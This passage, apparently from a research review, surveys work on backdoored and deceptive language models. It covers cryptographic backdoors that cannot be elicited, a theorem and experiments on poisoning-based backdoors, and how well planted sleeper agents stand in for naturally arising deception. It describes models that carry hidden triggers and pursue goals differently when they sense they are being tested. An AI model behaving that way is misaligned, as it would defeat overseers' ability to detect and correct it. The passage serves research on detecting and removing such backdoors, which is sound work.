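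Draguns and colleagues extended the idea to transformers in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024) by writing cryptographic operations directly into the weights. Their backdoor is meant to be unelicitable, meaning that even someone with the weights could not feasibly find an input that triggers it.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) show that for some programs it is also infeasible for a defender to recognise the trigger when it arrives, assuming that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what it computes. They give a small backdoored logical formula in which every part regularly receives every combination of inputs, so a search for components that are active only on the trigger would find nothing unusual.

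### Whether ordinary training produces such backdoors

None of these constructions plants its backdoor through ordinary poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors from poisoned data would be detectable, because they leave statistical traces. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if a set of labelled examples is enough to teach a model when to produce the payload, a defender with as many such examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use examples to install a rule that no efficient method can learn from them.

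Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as prompts. The easy trigger rule depended on the number at a secret position, and the hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. With 10,000 triggered examples, the poisoned models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new sequences, and models trained by the defender identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both sets of models did no better than chance. The poisoned models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

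The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, so it does not show that a defender without them can detect, activate or remove a backdoor. If the trigger is a random password, for example, a defender can learn it from one example but is unlikely to guess it. Training a second model to recognise triggers also does not explain how the backdoored model recognises them.

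Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their scrambled programs, but much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense. They suggest that access to the training process might help, since a defender with the secret key to their construction could easily find the trigger. Researchers in this field usually already know the trigger and can compare runs with and without it. The cryptographic results do not prevent them from explaining a known backdoor, but mean that a complete explanation of one backdoor cannot rule out another.

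It may sometimes be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for tasks whose correct answers have suitable mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear function of the input. It is unclear whether any useful part of language modelling has such structure.

### Planted and naturally arising behaviour

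Even a complete explanation of a planted sleeper agent may be of little use for understanding a model that becomes deceptive without poisoned data. Anthropic acknowledges that its own sleeper agent models provide little information about what natural deception would look like inside a network. A planted backdoor usually has a fixed trigger, which thousands of training examples connect to one payload. A naturally deceptive model might respond to many subtle signs that it is being tested and pursue a goal in different ways depending on the situation.

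Christiano and colleagues identify a related weakness in the analogy between planted backdoors and deceptive models. Their theory requires an attacker who can plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger, but a deceptive model's triggers would arise from its architecture and training data. Defences that train another model are also less reassuring against deception, because similar training might produce the same deception.

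Hubinger accepts that the experiments do not show that deception will arise. But he argues that if developers could not remove it, their only protection would be that training rarely produces it, and the arguments for that are uncertain. This is a good reason to study whether planted backdoors persist, but the premise that developers could not remove deception is less secure than it seemed in 2024. Training on an unrelated backdoor erased 56 of Huang and colleagues' 100 backdoors, and the replication of Hubinger's work produced mixed results. Natural deception could be easier or harder to remove than these planted backdoors.

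Planted models are easier to justify when the aim is to test methods. Sharkey and colleagues compare them to fruit flies and mice, which biologists study in depth so that they can check one another's results and build shared tools. Researchers can often tell when an explanation of a planted model is wrong, because they know the trigger and can train a matched control, but they might have neither for a naturally deceptive model. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that the field could develop methods that work only on small or artificial cases.

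This makes failures on planted models more informative than successes. If a method cannot explain a backdoor whose trigger is known and whose signal is unusually strong, researchers have little reason to trust it on a model whose trigger is unknown. Success shows only that the method works when the signal is strong. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about methods that identify how a model concludes that it is in training, since that step might be similar however the deception arose. Anthropic proposes, as a next step, finding training environments in which deceptive behaviour emerges without being planted, and creating such models safely in the laboratory. Researchers could then test their methods on triggers that nobody chose.
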